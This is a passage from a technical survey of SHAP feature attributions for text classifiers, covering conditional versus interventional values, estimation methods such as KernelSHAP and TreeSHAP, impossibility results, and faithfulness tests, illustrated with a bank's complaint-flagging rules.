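Conditional SHAP values can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example that also works with words. Suppose a classifier gives a message 3 points if it contains "stolen" and ignores every other word. Half of all messages contain both "stolen" and "police", and the other half contain neither, so the average score is 1.5.

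A message with both words scores 3, so SHAP has a rise of 1.5 to divide between them. Under the interventional choice, "stolen" gets all of it and "police" gets zero. Under the conditional choice, learning that the message contains "police" reveals that it also contains "stolen", so the expected score rises to 3 whichever word comes first. Each word then gets 0.75.

This doesn't contradict the dummy property, because "police" does change v, the expected score, even though it never changes the classifier's output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional choice is right because an analyst wants to know what happens when a program's inputs change, regardless of how those inputs are related in the outside world. They therefore regard Lundberg and Lee's shortcut as better than the definition it was meant to approximate.

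Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where conditional values gave credit to seven features whose weights were zero. They also showed that when exact values rarely recur in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the case. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders splits the credit equally. TF-IDF values are often nearly unique because they depend on the rest of the document. If an analyst matched them exactly, every word in a complaint could get the same attribution whatever its weight. Matching similar values instead reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

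### Calculating the values

An 80-word tribunal summary has about 10²⁴ subsets of words, so no program can apply the Shapley formula directly. Practical methods use the model's structure or a sample of the subsets.

| Method | Models | Cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SHAP | Linear | One multiplication per feature | None for interventional values |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees and tree ensembles | Grows with the size of the trees and the number of comparison messages | None for the chosen messages |
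| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees and tree ensembles | Grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth | No sampling noise, but only approximates conditional values |
| KernelSHAP | Any | One classifier run per sampled subset, multiplied by the number of comparison messages | Sampling noise |
| Grouped SHAP | Any | Fewer subsets, because words move together | Depends on the grouping, plus any sampling noise |

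For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and xᵢ its value in the document. These attributions add up to the difference from the average score, although Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant as the starting point. Shanto and colleagues, who explained a linear support vector machine for film reviews, describe their SHAP values as the TF-IDF value times the weight. That is the same formula with an average of zero, so it compares each review with an empty text. It also adds nothing to what an analyst could read from the weights.

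KernelSHAP works on any classifier. It fits a linear model to the scores of partial texts, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's kernel with the weight

(n − 1) ÷ [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where k is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting returns Shapley values if the regression covers every subset and has no penalty. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full one, so the fit has to match both exactly. For a text of 20 words, a subset with one word or 19 words gets about 49,000 times the weight of a subset with ten. LIME's kernel, by contrast, favours only the texts with few words missing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of regression to explain a text classifier, with a sampled set of masks.

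Sampling makes the result noisy. The noise is easiest to see in an older way of estimating Shapley values, which samples orders instead of subsets. In Rule B, "stolen" gets either 3 or 0 in each order, so its average over 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.15. Cutting that error to 0.015 takes 10,000 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse takes far fewer orders here, because "stolen" comes before "not" in exactly one of the two, so each pair averages 1.5.

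Chen, Covert and colleagues tested sampling methods on XGBoost models for which they could calculate exact SHAP values. KernelSHAP with paired samples was the most accurate on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that used more samples for the features with the most variable effects did better. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset also slowed the sampling methods down. A long document may slow them down in a similar way, since most of its words barely affect the score. Sampling takes the most computation with a transformer, which has to process every masked text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that SHAP takes far more computation than scores based on attention.

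TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. The program calculates the credit for each leaf and adds up the results. Because of linearity, it can also add up the results across the trees of an ensemble. The interventional version is exact for whatever comparison messages the analyst chooses, but the values depend on that choice. In a random sample of 100 of the bank's messages, the share containing "not" would typically be between 16% and 24%, which would put the value of "stolen" in Rule B between about 1.25 and 1.13.

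The path-dependent version needs no comparison messages. When a test concerns an absent word, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training messages went each way. Suppose a tree applies Rule B's 3 points by testing for "stolen" and then for "not". Only 5% of the messages that reach the second test contain "not", and "stolen" gets 1.41 points. If the tree tests for "not" first, its predictions stay the same, but 20% of messages go down the "not" branch and "stolen" gets 1.19 points. Averaging over orders of arrival is meant to remove the effect of test order. It does so when features are independent, but some of the effect remains when words are correlated. An explanation labelled only "TreeSHAP" is therefore ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues classify the original method as conditional, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022)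 treats the interventional version as the one in the later software.

Grouped methods add or remove several tokens together. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read tables as text, masks each table entry as a whole. Deleting only the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0", and the absurd age might change the model's output. *TabSHAP* then compares the average output with and without each entry over a sample of combinations. This takes less computation than estimating true Shapley values but does not apply their exact weights.

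Grouping words before calculating attributions can give different results from adding the attributions up afterwards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) calculates a value for each piece of a word and then sums them. In the rule that needs "card", "been" and "stolen", each word gets 1 point, so "been stolen" would get 2. If the analyst treats "been stolen" as a single unit, it and "card" get 1.5 each. The SHAP library's Partition method arranges tokens in nested groups and considers only the orders that keep each group together. With "been" and "stolen" in one group, "card" again gets 1.5, and the other two get 0.75 each. Considering fewer orders saves many runs of the classifier, but a different grouping would produce different attributions.

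### Log-odds or probabilities

All the attributions so far divide a score in log-odds. An analyst can also divide the probability, which sounds easier to explain to a customer. For "card not stolen", compared with an empty message, the results are:

| Word | Rule A, log-odds | Rule A, probability | Rule B, log-odds | Rule B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| not | −1 | −0.15 | −1.5 | −0.31 |
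| stolen | 3 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Total change | 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5 | 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50 | −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5 | 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06 |

As in the LIME example, converting the score to a probability creates interactions even in Rule A. Adding three points to the score raises the probability from 5% to 50% if the score starts at −3, but only from 99.3% to 99.97% if it starts at 5. A word can therefore get a much larger attribution in one message than in another, even though it adds the same amount to both scores. The linear formula also no longer applies, and a word's log-odds attribution alone doesn't determine its probability attribution.

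Log-odds and probabilities are both valid scales for the score. Log-odds show how the classifier adds up evidence, while a probability is the number staff may see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the classification score as the value before conversion to a probability, whereas the guardrail study explains the probability. The two scales are easy to mix up in practice because gradient boosting programs usually add up their trees in log-odds, while random forests usually average probabilities. An attribution of 0.3 may therefore mean something different for each.

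### Kumar and colleagues' objection

Kumar and colleagues accept the mathematics of Shapley values but doubt that dividing a payoff is a good model of explaining a decision. Part of their argument is that both ways of filling in absent features cause problems. Interventional SHAP gives the classifier inputs that could never occur. If a bank's feature list includes both the word "stolen" and the phrase "not stolen", the method may create a message that contains the phrase but not the word. A linear model still gets its usual attributions, but a forest's response to such an input is little evidence of how it treats real messages.

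Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a model of how all the features vary together, and the result depends on which features the analyst counts. Suppose a rule gives 3 points when "urgent" and "stolen" are both present, and each word independently appears in half of all messages. For a message with both, conditional SHAP gives each word 1.125 points. If the analyst also counts "police", which always appears with "stolen", the value for "urgent" rises to 1.25. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same classifier.

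Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity property, which they call additivity. It makes sense for models that add up evidence, but they see little reason to impose it on other models. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, so if the two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get larger values than relevant ones.

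Drawing on social science research, Kumar and colleagues also say that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. But SHAP usually explains why a score differs from the average, and there may be no case with an average score. Under Rule A, for instance, the average is −1.92, a score no message can have. People also find some comparisons more relevant than others, while a Shapley value averages over all of them.

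Lundberg and Lee had some evidence that people find Shapley values natural. They told 30 people that a patient has a sickness score of 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, then asked them to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided a prize among three men. The most common answers were closer to SHAP than to the other methods tested. This suggests that people find SHAP's division fair when asked to divide a total, but it doesn't show that a customer whose complaint was rejected wants a division.

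### Choosing the game to fit the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the different kinds of SHAP value answer different questions, so having several is not a fatal flaw. A refused borrower needs to know what the bank's model does, so the explanation should be "true to the model" and use interventional values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares less about the particular model, so it may be better for the explanation to be "true to the data" and share credit among related genes.

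The researchers compared interventional and conditional SHAP values on loan data and simulated gene data. For the Lending Club loans, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with interventional rankings. That result is close to guaranteed because, in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional SHAP value is w(x − average), which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. The gene test was more informative. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values found more of the 40 at every point in the ranking. Part of this advantage came from the model's L1 penalty, which tends to pick one gene from a related group. Adding an L2 penalty also spread the credit among related genes, without conditional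 values.

Conditional values may also help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a proxy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. If the missing feature were race, this could be a useful warning, although the researchers note that a simple analysis of correlations could reveal it too. Neither choice shows what would happen if a feature changed in the outside world and altered others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a version that does, but it requires knowing which features cause which.

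This reply answers the complaint that there are too many Shapley values fairly well. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a text classifier, the report would have to state at least what replaces an absent word, which messages form the comparison, how the software groups tokens and whether the score is a probability.

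The reply is less successful against the complaint about averaging, although a careful choice of baseline can help. If the customer asks why the bank treated "card not stolen" differently from "card stolen", the analyst can use "card stolen" as the baseline. The two messages differ by only one word, so "not" gets the whole change of −3 under Rule B, as it does with integrated gradients. This matches the effect of removing "not". When a message and its baseline differ by several words that interact, SHAP again averages over messages that nobody wrote, and a word's attribution may not match the effect of changing it.

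## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

When SHAP compares Rule B's score for "card not stolen" with its score for an empty message, it gives 0.5 points to "card", −1.5 to "not" and 1.5 to "stolen". An additive rule can produce exactly the same attributions:

Rule C: score = −2 + 0.5(card) − 1.5(not) + 1.5(stolen)

Both rules score the message at −1.5, but they react differently if the customer leaves out a word.

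| Message | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|
| card not stolen | −1.5, not flagged | −1.5, not flagged |
| card stolen | 1.5, flagged | 0, not flagged |
| card not | −1.5, not flagged | −3, not flagged |

Anyone who sees only the score and the attributions can't tell whether the bank would have flagged the message without "not". Researchers have proved that similar ambiguities affect whole classes of models, but their proofs differ in what they assume and what they count as a failure.

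### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two questions that people often use attributions to answer. The first is whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, which a loan applicant might ask about income. The second is whether the output changes at all when a feature changes within a given range. A hospital might ask this to find out whether an X-ray model relies on a watermark.

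For a flexible enough class of models, SHAP and integrated gradients provably can't guarantee better answers to yes-or-no questions about a model than random guessing. However someone turns an attribution into a yes or a no, the worst-case rate of correct yeses is no higher than the worst-case rate of false yeses.

Suppose a classifier uses only the share of capital letters in a complaint. It gives a complaint with 10% capitals a score of 2, and its average score is 1. The SHAP value for the share of capitals must then be 1, because attributions add up to the difference from the average. But the score could still rise, fall or stay the same as the share increases slightly from 10%, because the scores of other complaints can keep the average at 1 in each case.

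The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously near the example and that some of the comparison data lies outside the range in question. The class of models must also be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and for linear models SHAP gives the correct answer to both questions. The theorem doesn't directly cover trees or features that record only whether a word is present, although Rules B and C show that the same problem can arise with words.

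People use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, even if it is meant only to divide a score. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

The worst case might also be rare in practice, so the researchers tested trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then asked both questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the tests used text.

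Changing the feature and running the model again is more reliable. In one of the paper's examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, a single feature needs five runs. For a word that is either present or absent, one run without it is enough.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to whole groups can avoid this failure. Grouping also helps with Rule B. If an analyst treats "not stolen" as one unit, SHAP gives it zero, which matches the effect of deleting both words.

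### Credit for an irrelevant word

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge attributions by a different standard. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the model's answer and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. They call all other features irrelevant.

For Rule B and the customer's message, the only such set is "not" by itself. "Stolen" is therefore irrelevant, yet SHAP gives it an attribution as large as that of "not", with the opposite sign. This example isn't entirely fair to SHAP, because relevance is defined here by the yes-or-no answer, while SHAP divides the score among the words.

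*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a two-feature example that avoids this objection. Suppose a bank's program assigns each message an urgency level. Any message containing "stolen" gets level 1. Other messages get level 2 if they contain "hacked" and level 0 if they don't. A customer's message contains both words, so it gets level 1.

| Order of arrival | stolen | hacked |
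|---|---|---|
| stolen, hacked | 1 | 0 |
| hacked, stolen | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |

SHAP gives all the credit to "hacked", although the message would get level 1 with or without it. "Stolen" gets zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out in the average, even though it alone determines the level and deleting it would raise the level to 2.

"Hacked" would matter in a message without "stolen", which is a reason to give it credit when describing the program in general. But that credit doesn't help a customer who wants to know why this message got level 1. The definition of relevance also has a weakness, because it considers every combination of features, so a word can count as relevant because of a message that nobody would write.

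*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open how common they are. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) construct an example of misranking in which the output changes too smoothly for sudden jumps to be the cause.

These proofs concern exact Shapley values, and estimating them can add further errors. When Huang and Marques-Silva ran the SHAP software on small classifiers derived from decision trees, its ranking of the features fully matched the ranking by exact Shapley values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

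### A repair and its cost

Létoffé and colleagues kept the Shapley formula but changed the payoff, so that a set of features gets 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. They proved that a feature's value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the urgency example, "stolen" has a value of 1 and "hacked" has a value of 0. The table shows the results for "card not stolen".

| Word | Rule A, SHAP | Rule A, repaired | Rule B, SHAP | Rule B, repaired |
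|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| stolen | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The repaired values work well for Rule B, but they lose information about Rule A. Rule A always flags a message that contains both "card" and "stolen", so the two words share the credit equally despite their very different weights. "Not" gets zero even though it lowered the score. Repaired values are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer. They are useful for finding out what guaranteed a decision, but not how the evidence added up.

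Repaired SHAP values can also be harder to calculate than ordinary ones. For some logical circuits, fast methods exist for the ordinary values but not for the repaired ones, unless P = NP. The program nuSHAP estimates the repaired values. For complex models, it checks each guarantee against only a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could break the guarantee.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. Average agreement was 0.69 to 0.84 for single decision trees, 0.31 to 0.53 for logistic regression, and 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees. They take this as evidence against SHAP. But agreement was modest even for logistic regression, where anyone can check the weights, which suggests that some of the difference arises because the two methods measure different things.

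### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about a model. They start with all the models someone considers possible, such as every decision tree with up to three levels of tests. Seeing the output for one input rules out the models that would have given a different output, and seeing the explanation as well may rule out more.

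Ruling out a few models isn't enough for them to call an explanation informative. The remaining class must also be less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = average of [the largest value of (1/n) × Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) for any f in F]

Here F is the class of models, x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn inputs, and each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1. A class has high complexity if it nearly always contains a model that fits the random labels well. An informative explanation rules out enough models that the remaining class fits random labels less well than the original class did.

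Interactions between words matter because they add more unknowns than an explanation can determine. A rule for three words that allows any interaction has eight scores, one for each combination of words. The customer's score and three SHAP values provide four equations, which leave four numbers undetermined. An additive rule has only a starting score and three weights, so the same four equations determine it. With 20 words, an unrestricted rule has 1,048,576 scores, but an explanation provides only 21 equations.

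Günther and colleagues proved the following results.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, or additive models built from them | Trees up to a fixed depth, or functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Linear functions, or functions whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
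| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |

SHAP fails on deep trees because its values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can assign those inputs whatever outputs produce the required attributions and still fit any labels on a random sample of other inputs. An anchor without exceptions avoids this problem because the model gives the same answer throughout the region the anchor covers.

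The proof assumes continuous features, whose exact values hardly ever repeat. Words that are either present or absent are more like the known grid, with two possible values per word, so SHAP may count as informative for them. But the grid proof uses at least as many random inputs as there are cells other than the customer's, which would be over a million for 20 words. The definition of informative also covers only whether an explanation provides any information, not whether it provides enough to be useful.

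Limits on tree depth may not help much in practice either. Merging all the trees in Shanto and colleagues' film review model could produce a single tree about 900 tests deep. The proof of the guarantee for trees of depth K uses at least 2ᴷ random inputs, which would be about 10²⁷¹ for this tree.

Günther and colleagues address the objection that a customer wants one decision explained, not the whole model reconstructed. They reply that explanation methods already probe the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that presenting an explanation differently cannot add information it lacks. They suggest that developers also disclose limits on the model's complexity, or show that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar inputs.

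### Why additive models escape

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that when interventional SHAP is applied to a generalized additive model, each feature's attribution equals the value of that feature's function at the input minus the function's average. This holds however strongly the features are correlated. For conditional SHAP, the proof requires independent features.

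They also show what happens to interactions. Any model can be written as a sum of single-feature effects, pair effects, three-way effects and so on, and the Shapley value for feature i is

φᵢ = its own effect + ½ × its pair effects + ⅓ × its three-way effects + …

Rule B, for example, is the same as

score = −2 + 0.5(card) + 3(stolen) − 3(not)(stolen)

SHAP splits the pair effect of −3 equally, which leaves 1.5 for "stolen" and −1.5 for "not". Rule C has no interaction but gets the same values. Bordt and von Luxburg's extended version, n-Shapley values, can include separate values for pairs. It gives 3 to "stolen", 0 to "not" and −3 to the pair, so it distinguishes Rule B from Rule C.

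This extra detail soon becomes hard to read. An 80-word summary with no repeated words has 3,160 pairs of words and 82,160 groups of three. Larger interactions are also hard to estimate. On an artificial function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way one because a precise measurement would have needed too many samples.

The positive result is consistent with the finding that SHAP is uninformative for additive models built from deep trees. SHAP recovers only one point on each feature's curve, and with deep trees the rest of the curve can take almost any shape. A feature that records only whether a word is present or absent has just two points on its curve, so its SHAP value and average frequency are enough to calculate its weight.

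Attributions are therefore most reliable for models that are already easy to interpret. For a linear word-count model, SHAP values in log-odds are accurate, but they add little to what the weights already show. For tree ensembles with deep interactions, as for transformers, SHAP loses information about how words act together because it reduces their joint effects to one number per word. TreeSHAP can calculate those numbers exactly for tree ensembles, but this doesn't recover the lost information.

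A developer can make boosted trees easier to explain by limiting their depth. If each tree makes only one test, the log-odds score is additive however many trees there are. With two tests on each path, the score has no interactions among more than two features. This favours many shallow trees, whereas Bassan and colleagues' work on the amount of computation required favoured a few deep ones.

### How far trained models depart from additivity

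These theorems mostly show what can happen within a class of models, not how often it happens in trained text classifiers. A transformer could be nearly additive on a long review in which many words express the same opinion, but depend strongly on interactions between words in "card not stolen".

Bordt and von Luxburg measured interactions in several types of classifier trained on four small tables of data. The amount of interaction varied widely among boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by its most similar training examples. More interaction didn't always improve accuracy. The nearest-neighbour models had a lot of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive models.

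An analyst can check a suspicious pair of words by deleting each word separately and then both together. Under Rule A, deleting "not" from "card not stolen" raises the score by 1 and deleting "stolen" lowers it by 3, which add up to the joint effect of −2. Under Rule B, the separate effects are +3 and 0, which add up to +3, but deleting both words leaves the score unchanged. This three-point difference is the interaction between the words, which the SHAP values do not show.

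## Tests of faithfulness on text classifiers

Theorems show what attributions can get wrong, but a bank needs tests to find out how often they go wrong on its own classifier. Testing is difficult because there is usually no list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers either remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, or build a classifier whose reasons they already know.

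### Removing words and watching the score

Most removal tests report comprehensiveness, sufficiency or both:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without its top k words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top k words alone)

Here p is the probability of the class that the model chose for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the words the model relied on should lower p. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone should give nearly the same p as the full text. Researchers usually average over several values of k. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) removes or keeps 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

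A deletion curve shows the probability as words are removed one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. An insertion curve shows the probability as the words are added to an empty text in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

Rule A flags "card not stolen" with a fraud probability of 0.62. Its weights rank "stolen" first as evidence of fraud, "card" second and "not" last. Removing "stolen" lowers the probability to 0.08, while "stolen" on its own has a probability of 0.73. The table compares this ranking with its reverse.

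| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, top word | Sufficiency, top word | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stolen, card, not | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| not, card, stolen | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The correct ranking wins on all four measures. Its sufficiency is negative because keeping only "stolen" also removes "not", which counted against fraud.

These measures depend on how an explanation ranks the words, not on the size of the attributions. An explanation that gave "stolen" 300 points, "card" 2 and "not" 1 would score as well as the true weights. A poor score can also be due to the model rather than the explanation. Suppose a linear model starts at −2 and adds 0.1 for each of 40 words in a complaint. Its probability is 0.88, and removing any one word lowers it only to 0.87, so comprehensiveness for the top word is 0.01 even though the attributions are exact.

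An early comparison, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2020), tested explanation methods for faithfulness and several other properties on three tasks and three types of model. Gradient-based methods did best overall, according to Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022).

More recent results favour SHAP over attention. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) fine-tuned four transformers on film reviews and on social media posts that might contain hate speech. In 200 texts of each kind, they masked the one, three or five tokens that each method ranked highest. For DeBERTa, the most accurate of the four, masking SHAP's top five tokens changed the model's confidence by an average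 of 49% on reviews and 40% on posts. The figures for attention's top five were 33% and 25%. SHAP had a similar lead with the other three transformers.

Firmawan and Darnoto conclude that explanations are less faithful on the posts, but the smaller changes may have another cause. Only about 6% of the posts contain hate speech, so the right answer is nearly always "not hateful". A model can predict this because a post has no hateful words, in which case masking harmless words would barely affect the prediction. Firmawan and Darnoto also report how consistent each method is across the two kinds of text, but these figures are hard to interpret. They define consistency as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's, which should give one number per model, yet they report separate numbers for SHAP and attention.

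Hase and colleagues used a tougher comparison, a random search that tried sets of words and kept whichever scored best. Every method got the same amount of computation. On six text datasets, LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients did not consistently beat this random search. The only method that did was a more systematic search that the researchers had designed. The usual methods may be poor at finding the words that matter, but the test also favors methods that search directly for the best score, because it ranks methods by that score.

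### Texts unlike the training data

Removing words produces texts that a classifier would not normally receive. If its confidence drops, the cause may be that an important word is missing or that the remaining text is unusual.

Hase and colleagues think this familiar objection is not quite right. For a given trained model, replacing the words certainly changed the output. But they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and the model never learned from that data how to treat these strange texts. Its response to them therefore depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Two training runs could produce models that agree on every real message but get different explanations with different scores.

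Their clearest example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in that training. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for an input it was never trained to classify.

Their remedy is to include such texts in the training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. It helped more than better ways of removing words, such as hiding them from the attention calculation. But it requires retraining, so it can't improve the explanations of a model that a bank has bought and can't change.

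Delaunay's November 2026 audit, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, shows how much it matters how words are removed. It covers small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When the smallest model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.66 when Delaunay deleted words and 0.58 when a mask token replaced them. The comprehensiveness of a random ranking rose from 0.20 to 0.30. SHAP's lead over random therefore shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, probably because the mask tokens themselves disturbed the model.

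The same problem may explain an odd result in El Kacemi and colleagues' October 2026 study of human rights judgments. They kept the tokens that SHAP ranked highest, masked the rest, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.129 when they kept 1% of the tokens (about five in a full-length input) and 0.128 when they kept 10% (about 51). If SHAP had identified the important tokens, keeping ten times as many should have brought the predictions closer to the originals. The rankings may also have been poor because KernelSHAP estimated as many as 512 attributions from only 128 sampled variants.

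That study mainly tested whether a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes would also affect explanations. Over five training runs, the penalty made little difference to accuracy or measured disparities between groups. But sufficiency got worse in every run, rising on average from 0.128 to 0.170 when the researchers kept 5% of the tokens. Integrated gradients showed a change in the same direction, as did SHAP in a control test that paired the penalty's stereotype-related words at random instead of with their opposites. El Kacemi and colleagues warn that masking may account for part of the effect. If the rest of the effect is real, a bank that retrains a classifier should test its explanations again even if accuracy hasn't changed. The bank also can't use explanation scores to judge whether the new version is fairer.

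Unnatural inputs should be less of a problem for word-count models, because any given message lacks most of the words on their list, so zero counts are common in the training data. Forests are less predictable than linear models, though, since deleting words can produce combinations that were not in the training data.

### Planting the answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid guessing at a model's reasons by planting one. They invent tokens that don't occur in the original texts, insert them into copies of real examples, and set each copy's label according to a simple rule. They tried three rules:

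- Single token: one marker means the label is 0, and another means it is 1.
- Token in context: the markers decide the label only if a further special token is present.
- Ordered pair: both markers are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They then train one model on the original data and another on a mixture that also includes the altered copies. For BERT, the models trained on the mixture were right on at least 99.7% of new texts containing a shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have relied on the markers. A faithful explanation should rank those markers at the top, which can be checked without deleting anything from the text.

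Bastings and colleagues used this test on LIME and three kinds of gradient method, with BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on BERT. Details such as the baseline, or whether the method explained the probability or the score before it was converted to a probability, could make a large difference. A customer therefore cannot judge how reliable a supplier's explanations are just from knowing that the supplier uses "integrated gradients".

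Delaunay ran a similar test that included KernelSHAP. The models received routine medical notes containing code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt", with an instruction to treat a note as urgent if certain code words appeared. The table shows the share of code words that each method ranked at the top, counting only cases where the model followed the instruction. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one word at a time and records the change in probability.

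| Rule for treating a note as urgent | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Either of two code words | 71% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Any of three code words | 64% | 57% | 100% | 41% |
| Two code words together | 100% | 98% | 100% | 23% |

Leave-one-out works poorly when any of several words can trigger the rule, because after it deletes one, another still triggers it. LIME probably does poorly for a related reason, since it gives most weight to variants close to the original, which usually contain at least one code word. KernelSHAP also gives a lot of weight to variants with only a few words left, where a single code word determines whether the rule applies.

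This is good evidence that SHAP can find decisive words in a transformer, although each row rests on fewer than 30 evaluations and the notes are short. However, when two code words are present, SHAP splits the credit equally whether the rule requires both or either, so the split doesn't show how the words work together. Delaunay could usually tell the two rules apart by measuring the interaction between each pair of words. On the log-odds scale, this identified the right relationship in every case with the "either of two" rule, in 89% of cases with "any of three" and in 92% with "two together". On the probability scale, the figures were 82%, 57% and 100%.

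Removal tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the difference between LIME and KernelSHAP. On the smallest model, both had a comprehensiveness of 0.66 on the sentence pairs, and they scored 0.46 and 0.45 on descriptions of emergency patients. Perhaps those texts rarely contain several words that could each decide the answer alone. Complaints to a bank might well contain them, since a customer who writes "stolen" may also write "theft" and "fraud".

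### Comparing SHAP with known weights

Another way to get a known answer is to explain a model that people can already read. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, did this with logistic regression. They trained it on TF-IDF values for 30,000 words and phrases to separate reliable from unreliable news. Each article had its publisher's label, so a model could do well by recognising the publisher. When the researchers tested the models only on publishers absent from the training data, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 74.5%. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell further, from 91.3% to 75.4%.

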